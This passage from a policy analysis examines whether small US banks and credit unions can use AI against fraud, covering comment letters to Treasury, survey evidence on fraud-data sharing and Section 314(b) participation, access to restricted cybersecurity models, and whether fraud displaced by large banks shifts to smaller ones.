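The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, addressed Treasury's finding on data more directly than either trade association did. In its August 2024 letter on AI, the federation agreed that AI had proved useful against fraud and argued that institutions undermined it by failing to share information. It wanted regulators to make fraud data sharing a goal whether or not AI was involved. It cited places where sharing fraud data is compulsory, such as Brazil, where institutions must report fraud to the central bank to use its instant payment system.

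The Consumer Federation wrote that Treasury had criticized banks for their reticence and questioned why a clearinghouse for fraud data did not already exist. The second claim overstated Treasury's position, since Treasury had found only that no clearinghouse was available. The question was the Consumer Federation's own, and it was reasonable given how many institutions said they valued pooled data and how few took part.

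The Consumer Federation supported sharing but warned about people losing access to banking. Banks already turn away many applicants flagged by automated identity and money laundering checks, often when the applicants lack documents. The Federation feared that more automation would leave fewer chances for a person to overrule a faulty model, and it wanted a human to review denied account applications. It also worried that banks would defend unfair or discriminatory account closures as fraud prevention, and said there was no basis for claiming that members of legally protected groups commit more fraud.

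Sharing fraud data could make a mistaken suspicion more harmful. A customer wrongly suspected by one bank can currently try another, but if the first bank reports the suspicion to a shared database, the second may refuse too. The Consumer Federation acknowledged that more data could also clear people, suggesting that models might use foreign government records to verify immigrants' identities. Which effect is larger would depend on how quickly a person could find and correct a mistaken report.

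The Consumer Federation was also less willing than the trade groups to let banks rely on vendors. It argued that supervisors should verify that banks understand the lending models they buy, because existing guidance makes banks responsible for the risks their vendors create.

### Treasury's summary in December 2024

Treasury received 103 letters responding to its request on AI and summarized them that December. Some respondents doubted that small firms could manage the risks of outside AI by themselves, since these firms often lack the bargaining power to make a vendor accept their standards. Many also said that switching AI vendors could be expensive and difficult.

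Some respondents wanted standards that would let firms share transaction records to detect illicit finance. Others suggested that Treasury collect and distribute data on suspicious transactions to improve anti-fraud models, or that someone develop a model dataset for financial firms to train on. One respondent blamed imprecise AI for a rise in wrongly closed bank accounts and said banks had no process for appealing the closures.

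Treasury's own recommendations were more cautious. It encouraged agencies to keep exploring ways to help smaller firms develop and use AI, and it repeated a call for Congress to give regulators adequate power over the outside companies that serve financial firms. It also suggested that regulators consider clearer standards for data privacy, security and quality, after further study. Treasury recommended that government and industry share more information about data standards, risk-management practices and AI, but none of its five recommendations called for a pool of fraud records.

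## Where the views part and what the evidence since 2024 shows

Treasury, the small-bank groups and the consumer advocates left four questions open: whether small institutions need to build their own AI, how much pooling data would help them, whether sharing can stay voluntary, and whether fraud blocked at large banks moves to small ones. Surveys since 2024 bear on these, though most asked bankers for their impressions and few published results by institution size.

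### Building or buying

The ICBA thinks a community bank can manage without building its own AI, as long as vendors sell good products and examiners let the bank rely on them. Treasury saw real advantages in building it. Revell (2026) suggested another option in *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations*: business licenses for general-purpose AI, which could free community banks from the constraints of a handful of core vendors. Ni (2026) reported in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* that executives at banks that rely on vendors for AI wanted regulatory standards to account for the added risk.

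By then many community banks were using AI, but cautiously. In the *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026) by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, about 53 percent of respondents were piloting AI or using it in a limited way for specific functions. The question covered AI of any kind, so a bank that drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that scores payments. The survey is also voluntary, and CSBS (2024) cautioned that it had not tested how well its 367 respondents that year represented the industry.

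Small institutions still rely on outside companies for much of their technology. Almost 60 percent of the community banks in Wolf & Company's *2026 AI Adoption & Maturity in Banking* (2026) were prioritizing partnerships with financial technology firms. In PYMNTS's *Credit Union Tracker® Series Report*, 42 percent of credit union executives said in 2024 that reducing fraud losses was a top objective of such partnerships, up from 28 percent a year earlier.

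It is harder to tell whether the products work well enough. In CSI's *Fighting Fraud on All Fronts*, more than eight in ten of the bankers surveyed rated their defenses against card and check fraud as highly or very effective. But they were assessing their own banks, and CSI is itself a core provider.

The *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) from Federal Reserve Financial Services, the Fed's payment-services arm, found broad increases in both fraud attempts and losses. It draws on a late-2025 survey of 403 institutions, 58 percent of them with less than $1 billion in assets. To find mule accounts, 71 percent reviewed new account holders by hand, 36 percent used automated review at opening, and only about three in ten screened payments in real time. Almost half said they identified such accounts when they lost money.

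Vendors already sell real-time screening, so many of these institutions could improve their defenses without building their own tools. But they may struggle to integrate a purchased tool with their other systems. One regional bank told the surveyors that "limited system integration and data visibility" delayed its detection of unusual activity.

A fair test of whether it is better to build a fraud model or buy one would run a large bank's in-house model and a vendor's model on the same small banks' payments, then compare the frauds caught and the false alarms raised. Neither large banks nor vendors have much reason to publish such a comparison. A core provider could more easily publish results across its client banks, which would at least show whether some small institutions get much better protection than others from the same product.

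### Access to the strongest models

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and restricted access to it. American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* reported that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the 12 companies in the initial group, Project Glasswing. Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were reportedly experimenting with the model too. In May Anthropic allowed its partners to share their findings with community and regional banks outside the program, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*.

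An executive order in June then directed agencies to make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain for operators of critical infrastructure, including community banks. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an account of the order by the law firm K&L Gates, notes that the tools could include the most advanced models "where appropriate". It is unclear whether an ordinary community bank would qualify for those models.

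Access to a model that can find software flaws might not, by itself, help a small bank much. *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* (Dortch, 2026), written for the ICBA, notes that community banks lack the in-house developers and software teams that large banks have. If a model finds a flaw in a core provider's software, the bank usually has to wait for the provider to fix it. A core provider's access to such a model may therefore matter more to small banks than their own.

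Cheaper models might also be good enough for some of the work. The security firm Aisle gave small open models, which anyone can download, the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. The models "recovered much of the same analysis", according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. The result is limited, because analyzing a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it in a large program.

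For fraud, general-purpose models could plausibly shrink the capability gap but barely change the data divide. A model that writes software could help a bank with two technical employees build a fraud detector or question a vendor about one, but it cannot identify which of last year's payments were fraudulent. The small bank in the earlier calculation would still have only 20 cases of each kind of fraud to test the detector on, and it might have trouble getting its transaction history from its core provider.

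### What pooled data adds

Few people in this debate deny that information from other banks is useful. They disagree about, or don't know, how much a small bank would gain from a shared pool of data for training models.

PYMNTS's *How Data-Sharing Consortium Approaches Are Beating Back Bank Fraud* gives the example of a fraud ring that attacks several banks from the same internet address. Each bank might see nothing unusual, while a group that combines the banks' records could spot the repeated address. This is a good reason to expect data sharing to help, but PYMNTS did not measure a benefit for small institutions.

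Trials of joint training do produce measurements, but often from artificial data. The federated learning experiment by Roth and colleagues, in which five simulated banks trained a common model without exchanging transactions, produced large gains, but the banks were all the same size. Swift, which runs a messaging network for international payments, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, have also tested joint detection on artificial transactions. Such trials can show that the method works technically, but not how a model would handle the habits of a real farm bank's customers.

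There is some evidence from real institutions about simpler kinds of sharing. In a survey by Federal Reserve Financial Services, 53 percent of institutions said they identified mule accounts when another institution alerted them to possible fraud, compared with 36 percent that used automated review at account opening. These figures don't show how many accounts each method found. The alerts could also come late, for example when another bank was already trying to recover a wire transfer.

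Forty-one percent of respondents said that when another institution's warning led them to a mule account, the payment involved was most often a check deposit, while 20 percent said it was most often a wire. This gives some support to the ICBA's request that a shared database start with images of fraudulent checks, which would be useful even to a bank with no AI.

To measure the value of a training pool, researchers would need to run tests at real small banks. Each bank could test three models on later payments: one trained on its own records, one on the records of many small banks, and one on a pool that also included large banks. They would have to publish the results for each bank, because a good average could hide poor results from the pooled model at some banks. They would also need to keep the number of false alarms constant, since any model can catch more fraud by flagging more payments.

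### Whether voluntary sharing is enough

The ICBA wanted compulsory fraud reporting for the main payment types, while America's Credit Unions preferred to keep it voluntary where possible. The survey of 158 institutions that the Consumer Federation cited counts against the voluntary approach, because far more of them valued pooled data than took part in a pool. Datos Insights found much the same in interviews with 15 American fraud executives, who strongly wanted to collaborate but faced "formidable obstacles".

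Federal Reserve Financial Services asked institutions whether they had enrolled to share information under Section 314(b) and whether they used it to share information about fraudulent activity.

| Use of Section 314(b) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 27% | 23% |
| Enrolled but sharing nothing | 16% | 14% |
| Sharing case by case | 44% | 46% |
| Sharing regularly | 13% | 18% |

Participation may be rising, but the survey's margin of error is 6 points, so the changes could be due to chance. Even in 2025, more than a third of institutions shared nothing through this route.

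The ABA designed its exchange to speed up voluntary sharing by sending near-real-time alerts about suspect accounts. Paul Benda told American Banker that banks could feed the alerts into their own risk scores. His example was business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a hacked or imitated email account to redirect a payment. The ABA wanted to eventually admit every institution that Section 314(b) covers.

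The ABA first planned to launch the exchange in the first half of 2024. It was still doing technical, legal and compliance tests when a spokesperson told Fintech Nexus that it hoped to start a pilot with selected member banks that fall. There seems to be no public account since then of a full launch, how many banks joined or how much fraud they stopped. The pilot may have gone ahead without publicity, but it cannot yet count as evidence that voluntary sharing works.

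The ABA has made more visible progress with its Fraud Contact Directory, a simpler tool that does not supply data for models. It opened the directory to international banks in March 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The directory addresses a problem that one large community bank raised in the Fed survey, where it said that other banks sometimes did not respond when it tried to contact them about suspicious payments.

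Legal risk, which America's Credit Unions had called a main barrier, became a weaker reason not to share data in 2026. On June 12 Treasury issued guidance on when institutions can exchange customer information in real time and still be protected from liability. The guidance applies when they suspect fraud, money laundering, terrorist financing or other crimes, according to NTD's *Treasury Broadens Bank Data-Sharing Rules to Target Fraud* (2026). This appears to answer much of the credit unions' complaint that a plain case of check fraud might fall outside the safe harbor. But guidance cannot change the statute, and permission to share information about suspected crimes does not clearly cover the legitimate payments in a shared set of training data.

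If fear of lawsuits was the main obstacle, the guidance should raise the share of institutions that regularly exchange information well above 18 percent in the next few surveys. If the share barely moves, the main obstacle is more likely to be a lack of staff time or a weak incentive to help competitors.

Brazil's compulsory reporting runs through its central bank's payment system. The Federal Reserve would have less leverage over checks, because banks clear many of them without it. Compulsory reporting would also solve the participation problem but not settle disputes like Dempsey's over how to classify a fraudulent check.

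The industry work group supported by the Federal Reserve leaned towards a voluntary, industry-run system. If the industry pursued an exchange, the group wanted a governing body to vet participants, define permitted uses and find funding that minimized the cost of access. Low prices would help small institutions join, but would not by themselves persuade the largest banks to contribute.

### Where blocked fraud goes

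Treasury's prediction that fraud would shift from large firms to small ones has many supporters. America's Credit Unions told regulators that fraud losses fall disproportionately on smaller institutions, which often have weaker technology, but CU Times reported no figures from the group's letter. An examiner at the Kansas City Fed wrote in Community Banking Connections' *Cybersecurity Threats and the Risk Posed to Community Banks* (2025) that simpler defenses make community banks prime targets. Both may be right even if fraud has not shifted from large firms, since criminals can choose small banks first as easy targets.

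Many community bankers also see large banks as a source of the fraud they face. CSBS's *Community Bankers Remain Positive About Their Future Despite Concerns* records worries about lax check-fraud controls at big banks, which the bankers blamed on rules that limit the liability of the bank taking the deposit. If they are right, small banks' losses come from weak controls at large banks, not strong ones, as in Anchin's complaint.

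A general rise in fraud would also explain higher losses at small institutions. Reports of suspected fraud involving checks, cards, wires, mail and ACH transfers rose from 552,920 in 2020 to 1,165,642 in 2024, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *A Note from the Editors for This Special Fraud Issue*. Some of that increase could reflect more diligent reporting. But in ePayResources' mid-2024 *Payments Fraud Survey* of 443 respondents, 58 percent said check fraud had become more frequent, and 51 percent said the same of debit card fraud.

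None of these figures compares small institutions with large ones. The Fed's payment-services arm recorded the size of each institution it surveyed but did not publish fraud results by size. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2017) published tables by size, which might serve as a baseline, but they predate the gains from AI that large banks described to Treasury.

McDade (2026), testifying to Congress for the Consumer Bankers Association, said banks stop most fraud attempts before customers see them. That implies large banks thwart many criminals, but it doesn't settle whether those criminals then try a credit union or give up.

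Testing whether fraud moves from large banks to small ones would require data on losses and attempts by size of institution and type of fraud, before and after a large bank introduced new controls. Suppose the large bank's losses from accounts opened under false identities fell by $10 million, and similar losses at small banks rose by $3 million more than the earlier trend would suggest. If other explanations could be ruled out, about 30 percent of the blocked fraud, measured by losses, would have moved to small banks. Fraud with stolen passwords could help as a comparison, because a password for one bank does not give access to an account at another. If both kinds of fraud rose equally at small banks, a general increase in fraud would be the more likely cause.

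The evidence is slightly better for the related fear that weaker security will drive customers to large banks. Community Banking Connections cites a study by Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas of small banks hit by cyberattacks between 2005 and 2017. Customers moved deposits from the attacked banks to larger ones they considered more resilient. A cyberattack is usually more alarming than a run of bad checks, so ordinary fraud may have a much smaller effect.

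### What became of Treasury's pledges

The June 2026 guidance is probably Treasury's most useful step on fraud data since its 2024 report, because it deals with a barrier that small institutions had named. It came from a different administration and did not set up the data lake that Treasury had suggested.

Much of Treasury's other work concerned AI and cybersecurity more broadly. In February 2026 it announced six resources for financial firms on subjects including data practices, fraud and digital identity, and ICBA gave feedback on them, according to ICBA's *Treasury initiative to promote AI cybersecurity, risk management* (2026). In April it brought banks, technology firms and regulators together to discuss cybersecurity and risk management, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). These efforts may help a small bank choose and supervise an AI product,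 but they don't give the bank any fraud records.

The June executive order also told the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. The White House announced it in July as GOLD EAGLE. But the clearinghouse that Treasury found missing in 2024 was one for fraud data.

It is unclear what the surge team produced, or whether Treasury's payments bureau has given banks useful records from its own fraud cases. The bureau's check fraud records would be especially relevant to small institutions because many of their complaints concern checks. Judging whether Treasury kept this pledge would require knowing which records it released, how many small institutions received them, and whether the records arrived in time to stop a payment or were labeled well enough to train a model.
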